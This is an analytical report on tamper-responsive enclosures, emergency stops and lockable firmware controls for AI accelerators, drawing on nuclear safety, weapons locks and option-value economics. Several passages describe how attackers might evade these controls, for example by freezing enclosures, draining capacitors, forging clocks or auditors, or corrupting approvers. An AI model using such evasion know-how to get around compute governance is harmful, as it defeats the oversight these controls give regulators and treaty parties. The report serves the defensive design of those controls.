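The red button on a factory machine follows ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. When somebody presses the button, it latches, staying down and keeping the stop command active after they let go. The stop overrides the machine's other functions. To lift it, somebody has to release the same button by hand, usually by twisting or pulling it. The machine then stays stopped until somebody gives a separate start command.

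Suppose a worker presses the button because a conveyor has caught a colleague's sleeve. Without the latch, the belt would move again as soon as the worker let go. If a supervisor could reset the stop from a distant control room, the belt might restart while the colleague was still trapped. And if resetting the button also restarted the belt, nobody could check first that everyone was clear.

An abrupt loss of power can be dangerous, so the standard allows two kinds of stop. One cuts the power immediately. The other brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, which is safer for a heavy blade that needs powered brakes. An accelerator could similarly save its training job before it halts, unless the job itself is dangerous.

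Factories can let anyone press the stop button because a false alarm only means some lost production. That reason no longer applies if stopping the machine destroys it.

### Reactor protection and maintenance

Nuclear plants in the United States follow IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems that federal regulations incorporate. The standard requires that a protective action, once started, continue to completion, and that only a deliberate step by an operator return the system to normal. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A shutdown signal opens circuit breakers that cut the magnets' current, and the rods fall in within seconds. The breakers stay open until an operator resets them, even if the reading that caused the shutdown has returned to normal. Otherwise a fluctuating reading could stop the shutdown halfway.

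A deliberate step can still be a mistake. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps began to cool the reactor automatically, but the operators misjudged how much water it held and cut the flow within minutes, and about half the core melted.

Technicians also have to test and repair sensors while a reactor runs, so they need a way to take part of the protection out of service. Many plants measure each important quantity with four separate channels and shut down when any two detect a problem. If a technician bypasses one channel, any two of the remaining three can still shut the reactor down. IEEE 603 requires the system to still be able to protect the reactor during a bypass, and the control room must continuously show which part is out of service.

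A forgotten bypass was also part of the Three Mile Island accident. Somebody had left two valves in the emergency water supply closed, probably after a test two days earlier. The operators took about eight minutes to notice, and a maintenance tag hung over one of the indicator lights. Investigators concluded that the closed valves did not greatly affect the outcome, but they could have in another accident.

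Accelerators need maintenance too, and a technician replacing a cable may have to open the same casing an attacker would. Petrie and Aarne call for maintenance procedures that attackers cannot use to disguise tampering. A procedure modeled on the reactor rules might allow a bypass for only one enclosure at a time, keep other monitoring active, and record the bypass visibly in the chip's signed statements. The bypass should also expire automatically, so that nobody can leave it on by accident.

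### Codes on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In the early 1960s, the United States kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe, sometimes with only a few American guards. President Kennedy ordered the locks for these weapons in a June 1962 memorandum, since declassified. Much of the engineering remains secret, so public accounts rely on such documents, official handbooks and scholarly work.

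The crew does not normally hold the code. A higher command sends it with the order to use the weapon. Early locks used four digits, and later ones used six and then twelve. With four digits and unlimited attempts, a thief who tried one code every ten seconds would succeed within 28 hours. Later locks therefore lock the user out after a limited number of attempts. The limit is not public, but if it were ten, a thief guessing a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

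The lockout also lets anyone who can reach the keypad disable the weapon by entering wrong codes. A saboteur could likewise disable a chip that has a tamper response by drilling into it.

Some nuclear weapons have a separate disabling function that guards can trigger with a code if they are about to lose the weapon. It damages essential components without causing a nuclear explosion. Other weapons have sensors that detect an intruder and disable the weapon automatically. Designers use a reversible lock for everyday control and permanent damage for capture, because a thief would otherwise have unlimited time to defeat the lock.

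### Never without authority, always with it

Military planners want nuclear weapons to work whenever their use is authorised and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. A lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but a lost code, a broken keypad or an attack on the headquarters that holds the codes could prevent authorised use.

People who put readiness first may quietly bypass the lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for America's Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the missiles' launch code at eight zeros for years because it feared delays. The Air Force has disputed this. Britain openly made a similar choice by letting its missile submarine crews launch without a code from outside, so that an enemy cannot disarm the submarines by destroying the government.

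The same conflict applies to accelerators, but the stakes on the "always" side are lower. If a chip shuts down by mistake, its owner usually loses money and time, so a designer can accept more mistaken shutdowns than a general could. This is much less true when the chip runs a hospital service or when one fault shuts down thousands of chips together.

### Erasing the keys

When sensors in a flexHEG enclosure detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the private key that signs its statements. Petrie and colleagues treat permanent destruction of the accelerator as an optional further step.

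Without its key, the chip can no longer decrypt protected data or prove anything about itself, but its circuits still work. After a false alarm, the manufacturer could inspect the chip, fit a new enclosure and install a new key (re-provisioning). This requires rewritable key storage. A chip that derives its signing key from a secret in fuses, as the H100 does, could destroy that secret but could not store a new one in the same fuses. The manufacturer also has to be sure nobody altered the chip before it arrived for repair.

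Erasing the keys is enough to protect secrets, because a thief who opens the casing gets an accelerator without the model weights. If an agreement relies on verification, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, because a cheat would have to open many devices and inspectors would probably notice. If secrets are also at stake, they suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any that stop sending it.

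A promise about future use is harder to secure. Suppose a developer commits 10,000 accelerators to a training limit for six months, then decides in the second month to break the promise openly. It opens every enclosure, and every chip erases its keys. Other parties know immediately, but the accelerators can still do the calculations needed for training. The developer removes the guarantee processors and has 10,000 unrestricted chips. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can disable the enforcement.

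Destruction also makes failed attempts expensive. If attackers can free only one chip in five, they destroy four for each one they gain. If the shutdown only erased keys, those four chips would still be usable.

A designer might avoid destroying the chip by using the key that tampering erases to encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker. One unencrypted copy of the firmware would unlock every chip of that type, and a single dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

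### Three ways to destroy an accelerator

The flexHEG report considers the following methods:

| Method | How it disables the chip | Can a third party add it to an existing accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor discharge | Capacitors charge during normal operation, then release a damaging voltage into critical parts | Yes; the main chip needs no changes |
| Antifuses | The chip permanently changes thousands or millions of scattered bits that it needs in a particular pattern | No; the manufacturer has to design them into the chip |
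| Nanothermite | A small electrical pulse ignites a reactive material on the chip's surface, and the heat destroys components | The report does not settle this |

Petrie and Aarne describe the antifuse method as highly effective, but it could protect only future designs. Capacitors need relatively simple extra circuits, so they are the most practical choice for accelerators already in use. An attacker might try to drain the capacitors or cut their connection first, so they have to be inside the enclosure with the sensors. Petrie and Aarne call nanothermite more experimental.

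The sensors also need power while the accelerator is switched off, in a warehouse or on a lorry. A battery usually supplies it, but Immler, Obermaier and colleagues note that the drawbacks of battery-backed monitoring often discourage manufacturers from adopting these enclosures.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest physical unclonable functions as an alternative. The device measures tiny irregularities in its own enclosure and calculates a key from them. If somebody drills through the enclosure, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key. This works without a battery, even if the drilling happens while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne warn that producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks, so a running device also needs sensors that respond within milliseconds.

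An enclosure without a battery can lose its key while it is switched off, but it cannot destroy anything without stored energy, so an attacker who opens it in that state still gets working circuits. A designer who wants guarantees about future use therefore probably needs a battery or another energy reserve.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes prototype chips from the University of Vermont that both identify themselves by their irregularities and destroy their own circuits when compromised. This shows that the damage can come from inside the chip, but a large accelerator would need such damage in many places.

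### What security modules already do

Banks and other organisations keep important keys in hardware security modules, many of which are certified under the US government standard FIPS 140. At level 4, the highest, a module must detect an attempt to break in from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also either withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages or respond to them by shutting down or erasing its keys. The standard does not require the module to destroy its processor.

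Erasure can still make a module permanently unusable. IBM warns that this happens to its cards if they detect tampering or lose battery power, because they also erase the factory credentials that identify them as genuine. A customer who lets the batteries run down may therefore have to buy a new card, even though nobody tampered with the old one.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. Neither company publishes much about its physical defences, so the absence of a known attack is only moderate evidence that the devices are secure.

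One of the products, the ENFORCER SRX1, is a complete server. *Private Machines*, a listing on the website of the maker's business partner HashiCorp, includes the maker's claim that this was the first cloud-ready server certified to level 4 of FIPS 140-2. According to the listing, outsiders cannot reach the server's data even with physical access. The certificate supports the claim about data access only against the attacks that the standard covers, and NIST was due to move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list in September 2026.

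The newer version, FIPS 140-3, has a similar gap. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that its designers did not explicitly have attacks by states in mind. Petrie and Aarne think such attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters a great deal if the aim is to restrict use, because a government has no reason to spend more on freeing an accelerator than it would pay for an unrestricted one. It matters less for protecting model weights, since a thief may need to open only one enclosure.

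Heat is another obstacle to using this technology for AI. A security card uses perhaps a few dozen watts, while one Nvidia B200 accelerator uses 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure around both needs openings for air or liquid, and an attacker could try to reach through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio waves to check that nobody has disturbed it.

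### What false alarms cost

A false alarm that destroys an accelerator costs at least the price of a replacement. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that a Blackwell accelerator would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Prices in late 2026 vary by model and contract, so the table uses an assumed price of $40,000. It covers a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. A device-year is one device operating for one year.

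| False destructions | Accelerators lost per year | Cost per year | Cost per accelerator per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 device-years | 10 | $400,000 | $4 |
| One per 1,000 device-years | 100 | $4 million | $40 |

These losses are small for a fleet worth $4 billion. Even at the higher rate, the cost over a three-year working life is $120 per accelerator, or 0.3% of its price. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate an extra 1% to 2% for the whole flexHEG system.

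Large clusters already cope with far more frequent interruptions. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) uses figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 17,500 interruptions a year. Most interruptions do not ruin a chip, so the comparison is about lost work rather than lost hardware. It suggests that another 100 stoppages a year would barely affect training.

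The choice of sensors can move a design from the first row to the second. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system at a single point. But if an enclosure has ten sensors and each gives one false alarm per 10,000 years, the enclosure gives about one per 1,000 years. Requiring two of four sensors to agree, as in a reactor, would greatly reduce false alarms from single faulty sensors, but an attacker could then block the response by disabling three sensors instead of all four.

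Neither the average nor the voting rule helps with a fault that affects many devices at once. Tamper sensors detect unusual temperatures and rapid changes in temperature, because attackers can use heat or cold to make circuits misbehave. If the cooling fails, every accelerator in the building heats up quickly, and all the sensors correctly detect it.

Suppose 25,000 of the accelerators are in one building, and each year there is a 1% chance of a cooling failure severe enough to trigger them all. On average, that adds 250 destroyed accelerators a year, or 25 times the loss in the table's first row. In most years the building would lose nothing to this fault, but a single failure would destroy $1 billion of equipment, and the owner might wait many months for replacements.

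Cooling failures happen at well-run sites. In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on CME, one of the world's largest financial exchanges, for about ten hours. CME could resume once the equipment was working again, which would not have been possible if the heat had triggered a destructive response. A saboteur who gained control of a building's cooling could also cause such a failure without touching an accelerator.

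The size of each enclosure matters for the same reason. Some of Nvidia's racks hold 72 accelerators. If each enclosure surrounds a whole rack and triggers falsely once per 10,000 years, the fleet still loses ten accelerators a year on average, but it loses them 72 at a time, about once every seven years. A single successful break-in also frees 72 accelerators. However, Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, and spare accelerators inside could replace failed ones without anyone opening the casing.

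A designer can reduce the danger from shared faults by making different signals trigger different responses. An unusual temperature could trigger a latched shutdown and perhaps erase the keys, while only a breach of the enclosure would destroy the chip. Guillotine similarly separates the levels that switch equipment off from those that damage it. *Towards autonomous physical security defenses using machine learning* describes a prototype for battlefield devices that distinguishes two normal environments from four kinds of attack. The prototype's layered responses and recovery procedure reduced false alarms.

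This separation requires the breach sensors to keep working at any temperature an attacker can produce. Otherwise the attacker could freeze the enclosure, accept the loss of the keys and then open it undetected. A designer also has to keep the classifier from treating too many disturbances as harmless, since an attacker may study which ones it dismisses.

### Prototypes and tests

BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports a researcher's tests of small explosive charges on Nvidia P100s, an older data-centre model. The researcher argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than key erasure, because somebody with enough time could examine an intact chip and extract its secrets or copy its design. However, keys that have been successfully erased can't be extracted from an intact chip.

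Of the eight arrangements tested, four destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. The other three failed to destroy it or had unclear results. The researcher describes the best arrangements as reliable, but the published results list only one test of each, and no tamper sensor triggered the charges. Repeating the tests several times with modern accelerators would provide much better evidence.

Explosives would also be awkward to use in a data centre. The researcher says they would probably require storage permits, trained staff, shipping approval and safe disposal, and leaves a certified protective container to future work. These burdens are hard to reconcile with the claim that the method suits immediate deployment. Capacitors or antifuses would avoid most of them.

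Other researchers have worked on detecting tampering with radio waves. An anti-tamper radio sends waves through the inside of an enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect, which can reveal an inserted tool. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build a replica of the enclosure to learn how the signal responds. Its design adds a surface that can change how it reflects the waves, which makes the expected signal harder to imitate. Server fans make this method harder to use because their movement also changes the reflections.

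At least two companies are trying to sell protection for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h claims that TamperSec's enclosure stops attackers from making nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article from early 2026, reports that the enclosure is meant to fit existing servers. It also quotes Earendil, which promises "instant, irreversible hardware destruction upon tampering attempts". These claims come from the makers, and no independent test results support them.

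The same article found no active flexHEG projects and attributed the lack of progress to high development costs and weak commercial demand. Its author gave a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware would be on sale before 2030, but called the estimate largely intuitive.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their agenda ranked a tamper-proof module for protecting model weights as the eighth most important priority in AI security. Nobody had built one for GPUs, and companies estimated that doing so would take 18 months to four years. If they started in July 2026, when the agenda appeared, the module would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030.

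Tamper-evident enclosures could arrive sooner because they need no destructive mechanism and probably no battery. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and that deployment would be possible in one to three years. The approach would combine seals, cameras and inspections, as nuclear inspectors do. Governments that want an agreement before destructive enclosures are ready could use tamper-evident ones to detect cheating.

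## Deciding what to fix and what to leave adjustable

A designer who fuses a rule into a chip gives up the chance to correct it. Economists worked out the value of being able to correct a decision while studying projects that permanently change a landscape. Their standard result favours keeping a choice open when better information will arrive later. Arrow and Fisher reached it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached it independently the same year.

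### What an open choice is worth

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the result with a landowner who can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The owner learns the future benefits after the first decision but before the second.

Suppose developing the land earns 20 in the first period and 100 in the second, for a total of 120. Preserving it earns nothing in the first period, and in the second the preserved land turns out to be worth either 40 or 180, with equal chances, so 110 on average. An owner who compares averages will develop the land, because 120 is more than 110.

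But an owner who preserves the land can wait for the news. If the land proves to be worth only 40, the owner develops it then and earns 100 instead. Preserving it is therefore worth the average of 100 and 180, which is 140, so waiting is better. The difference is the option value:

option value = average of the better outcome − better of the two averages = 140 − 110 = 30

The option value cannot be negative, because an owner who learns nothing useful can carry on as planned. It is zero if the owner has no chance of learning more. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD therefore requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn for an option value to exist.

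A limit fused into a chip is permanent, while a limit in signed firmware can be changed later. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, requires hardware that verifies AI development to support secure updates, because people will find new threats and flaws and governments will change their policies. Designers will certainly learn a lot about AI during a chip's working life, so if nothing else mattered, they should fuse very little.

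### Harm from keeping the choice open

Failing to restrict something can also have irreversible effects. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that may never recover if pollution continues too long. A government that controls the pollution can let it resume if the lake proves to be in no danger, but if it waits and the fish die out, later controls may not bring them back. The government should therefore compare how useful new information would be after each choice, and in this case it would be more useful after early controls.

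A regulator can raise a strict training limit later but cannot recall a dangerous model that somebody has already trained and copied. That is a reason to start with a strict limit, though not necessarily to make it permanent.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility with opposite effects on timing. Money spent complying with a policy cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, while permanent damage favours acting now. In his first model, a government should adopt a costly permanent policy only when the harm from pollution is well above the level at which costs and benefits balance. With a 4% discount rate, no expected trend in the harm and 20% annual volatility, the harm must be twice that level. A designer who can postpone blowing a fuse has a similar reason to wait for more than a narrow advantage.

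These models also assume that the same decision-maker, with the same aims, makes both the early and the late choice. Under that assumption, the option value can't be negative, because the owner picks the better outcome. But someone who steals a signing key could use it to relax a control for their own benefit. Being able to relax a control can therefore do more harm than good, and locking the control removes that ability.

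### A simple model of locking

Four quantities describe the choice over the life of a control:

- *q* is the chance that the fixed rule proves wrong.
- *L* is the loss from being stuck with it.
- *a* is the chance that somebody captures or misuses the power to relax the rule.
- *D* is the resulting damage.

A fixed rule has an expected loss of *qL*, and an adjustable one has an expected loss of *aD*. Locking is therefore better when *a* is greater than *qL*/*D*. If *q* is 0.3, *L* is 10 and *D* is 100, the threshold for *a* is 0.03.

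| Chance of misuse (*a*) | Expected loss if adjustable | Expected loss if fixed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | Adjustable |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 | Fixed |
| 0.01, after a quorum cuts it from 0.05 | 1 | 3 | Adjustable |

All the numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units of loss. The last row shows that a designer can sometimes protect the power to relax a control instead of removing that power.

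The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that a lock never fails and that approvers correct an adjustable rule immediately. If an attacker instead has a 1% chance of defeating the lock, and slow approvers let a fifth of the loss *L* happen, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.03 to 0.034.

A fixed rule may also be too lax, which is a larger problem. Suppose the 0.3 chance that the rule is wrong consists of a 0.27 chance that it is too strict, at a loss of 10, and a 0.03 chance that it is too lax, at a loss of 100. The expected loss from a fixed rule is 5.7, so an adjustable rule is slightly better even when *a* is 0.05. A tighten-only rule is better than both, because approvers can tighten it if it is too lax and nobody can relax it. Its expected loss is the 2.7 from the chance that it is too strict, plus any harm from someone tightening it without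 good reason.

The damage *D* is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.003, and a quorum that cut *a* to 0.01 would still leave it too high. People who agree about the chip may disagree about whether to lock a control only because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Rules that others will believe

Sometimes a party wants a rule it cannot later relax. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to back down. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that says it will not build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. If people expect it to give in once the houses exist, they build there anyway, and the government then builds the defences.

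A government that promises to limit AI training has the same difficulty if it can sign a looser rule the next day. A lock makes the promise more believable if outsiders can verify it. In the model, this benefit is an extra amount *C* in favour of locking. If *C* is 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.03 to 0.015, so locking becomes better when *a* is 0.02.

Chip owners also want credible promises from regulators. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investment spending cannot be recovered, and concludes that stable, credible policy matters if a government wants firms to invest. A company about to spend billions on accelerators may value a permanent limit on how far regulators can tighten the rules.

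Locks do not always strengthen an agreement between rivals. Aarne and Petrie model two states that have agreed to restrict AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an unrestricted race is worth *W*. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the state that broke the agreement wins with probability *v*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. A state therefore keeps the agreement if

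*W* × (1 − *p*) × *v* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *v* is below 0.74. Monitoring lets the other side respond quickly, so *v* might be 0.6. The left side is then 0.81, and neither state gains by cheating. If locked rules held the honest side back and raised *v* to 0.8, the left side would be 1.08 and a state would gain by cheating.

The result depends heavily on *W*. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, *v* would have to be below 0.56. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than the formula implies.

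A commitment can also outlast the conditions that made it useful. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, its constitution shared power between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriot minority, for example by requiring separate majorities among each community's representatives to pass tax laws. The constitution made its basic articles unamendable, and Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed them by treaty. The minority had good reason to want this, since the majority could otherwise have voted its protections away.

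In 1961 Turkish Cypriot representatives blocked the renewal of the income-tax law in a dispute over other parts of the settlement. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed 13 amendments, several of them to articles that nobody could lawfully amend. Fighting broke out the next month and the shared government collapsed. The rigid constitution was one cause, because it left leaders of the two communities no lawful way to repair the arrangement, even if they had agreed on how to do it. Another was that they wanted different futures for the island. If accelerator owners likewise had no permitted way to change a control, they might remove it from their chips or buy chips without it.

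### Four parts of one accelerator control

A designer can fix some parts of a control and leave others adjustable. Suppose an accelerator limits the number of operations in one training run, and seven approvers govern this compute threshold. The chip uses a verification key to check the control's firmware, which contains the list of approvers and the code that counts their votes. The approvers hold the matching private key in seven shares, and six of them must cooperate to sign new firmware. They can change the threshold with fewer votes. The design also includes an emergency stop that halts the accelerator.

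The table applies the model to each part, again with illustrative numbers.

| Part | *q* | *L* | *D* | Fixing is better if *a* is above | Assumed *a* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification key | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Fixed |
| Compute threshold | 0.8 | 10 | 50 | 0.16 | 0.01 | Adjustable |
| List of approvers | 0.3 | 20 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Adjustable |
| Emergency stop | 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 | Fixed |

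**The verification key** should be fixed in the silicon, because anyone who could replace it could replace every other part of the control. The key can stay the same when the approvers change, because cryptographic methods let the current holders issue new shares of the same private key to a different group. The old shares still work, so at least two of the seven old holders must destroy theirs to prevent the old group from signing.

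Fixing the key is risky because theft of the key, or a mathematical advance against the signature method, would defeat the control on every chip that used it, and replacing those chips would take years. If the chance of this were 5% instead of 2%, fixing the key and leaving it adjustable would be equally good. Spare keys that use different signature methods would reduce the risk. Petrie and Aarne recommend methods that quantum computers could not break, but techniques for dividing a key into shares are less developed for those methods.

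**The compute threshold** should be adjustable, since almost any number will be wrong within a few years. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger does today, and a fixed limit would be much too lax. Better defences against misuse could also make some larger runs acceptable. Aarne and Petrie expect developers with the most computing power to stay ahead, and would rather tie the rules to the most advanced models than defend a fixed limit. Lowering the threshold could require four approvers, and raising it five.

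Critics can reply that if people can raise the threshold, they will do so whenever a powerful developer reaches it, since lobbying could bring about an increase without any theft. This is a serious objection. A 30% chance of an unjustified increase, for example, would be well above the 16% at which fixing the threshold becomes better. Anyone who expects such pressure should prefer a threshold that can be tightened but not relaxed. Fixing the number completely would be a poor remedy, because the limit would still become looser as training became more efficient.

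**The list of approvers** should be adjustable, but changing it should require the highest quorum in the system. Governments change, organisations close and people lose keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could act as a single approver, and the founders might want to add such a group later. They also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers every signature, so that an approver can't secretly sign two conflicting versions of the rules. This would also help the other approvers trust a new member.

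A state in the minority would probably object, as the Turkish Cypriots might have, that six approvers could expel the seventh and then write rules against it. A permanent seat would prevent that, but it would also let a hostile or defunct member keep its place for the life of the chips. If two members stopped taking part, the other five could never sign new firmware. Requiring six votes to expel a member seems a reasonable compromise for most members, but a major power may refuse to join without a permanent seat.

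**The emergency stop** should be fixed, so that no firmware update can disable it. It should halt the chip without damaging it, and restarting should need a separate decision. Any three approvers could order a stop. Since an uncooperative owner can block the order, the chip should also halt when its licence expires.

The main danger of a permanent stop mechanism is that attackers can always target it. Three corrupt approvers could halt every chip, and if a restart needed five votes, the four honest approvers could not reverse the order. To limit the damage, a stop ordered by three approvers could lapse after 14 days unless four voted to renew it, and the same three could be barred from repeating the order. These rules about who may order a stop belong in the adjustable firmware, since only the stop mechanism needs to be permanent.

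Stopping a hospital's system would also do far more harm than stopping a research project. If *L* were 100 instead of 10, it would no longer be clear that the stop should be fixed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that approvers might have a veto over chips used for AI research, while deployed systems ran under more dependable permissions. The stop could also differ between research chips and deployed systems.

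### Locks that expire, wait or start late

A lock with an expiry date gives some of the benefits of commitment without lasting for the life of the chip. A six-month lock covers only a sixth of a three-year working life, and the parties can use what they have learned when they decide whether to renew it. The chip needs a way to measure the six months. If it uses a clock, an attacker will try to make the clock run fast. If it counts its own working cycles, an owner can't reach the end early, but a chip that sits idle will stay locked for longer than planned. Rivals may also prepare to race when the lock ends, which is a reason to agree on renewal early.

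Approvers could also be required to publish a looser rule before it takes effect, as many smart-contract projects do with upgrades. For example, the notice period could be 14 days, during which any three approvers could cancel the change. If they would notice and cancel 80% of fraudulent changes, *a* falls from 0.05 to 0.01, as it did with the quorum in the earlier example. The notice period also delays honest corrections by two weeks, but this usually does little harm.

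The chip also needs evidence that somebody published the change. Petrie and Aarne face a similar problem when they propose delaying data that enters a group of chips. They suggest that an auditor could confirm having seen the data's hash some time earlier, or that the hash could appear in the history of a public blockchain. Either method could work for rule changes, but an attacker could also try to fake the auditor or the blockchain. If the approvers have been deceived, the people who are supposed to object may have been too.

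A trial period lets people use the control before it is locked. The designer could keep the rule in signed firmware for six months, correct any faults, and then blow the fuses. If the trial reveals two-thirds of the faults, *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If the 5% chance of misuse is spread evenly over three years, the chance of misuse during the trial is about 0.8%. The expected loss is then 0.83 from misuse during the trial plus 1 from the remaining faults, for a total of 1.83, compared with 3 for locking immediately and 5 for never locking.

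The calculation depends on what a trial can reveal. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the owner decided. But faults in a chip control often appear only when people use it. Six months of ordinary training would show whether the control crashes or slows legitimate work, but might never test the emergency stop or the replacement of an approver. The trial should therefore include practice stops, a change of approvers and paid attempts to break in.

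To make sure the trial ends, the authority could, as with forced updates, refuse new licences until the chip proves that its owner has blown the fuses. The last day of the trial is a good time to attack, because an attacker who controls the setting then can make a loose rule permanent. The chip should therefore report the exact value it is about to fuse, and the approvers should check it before they sign the final order.
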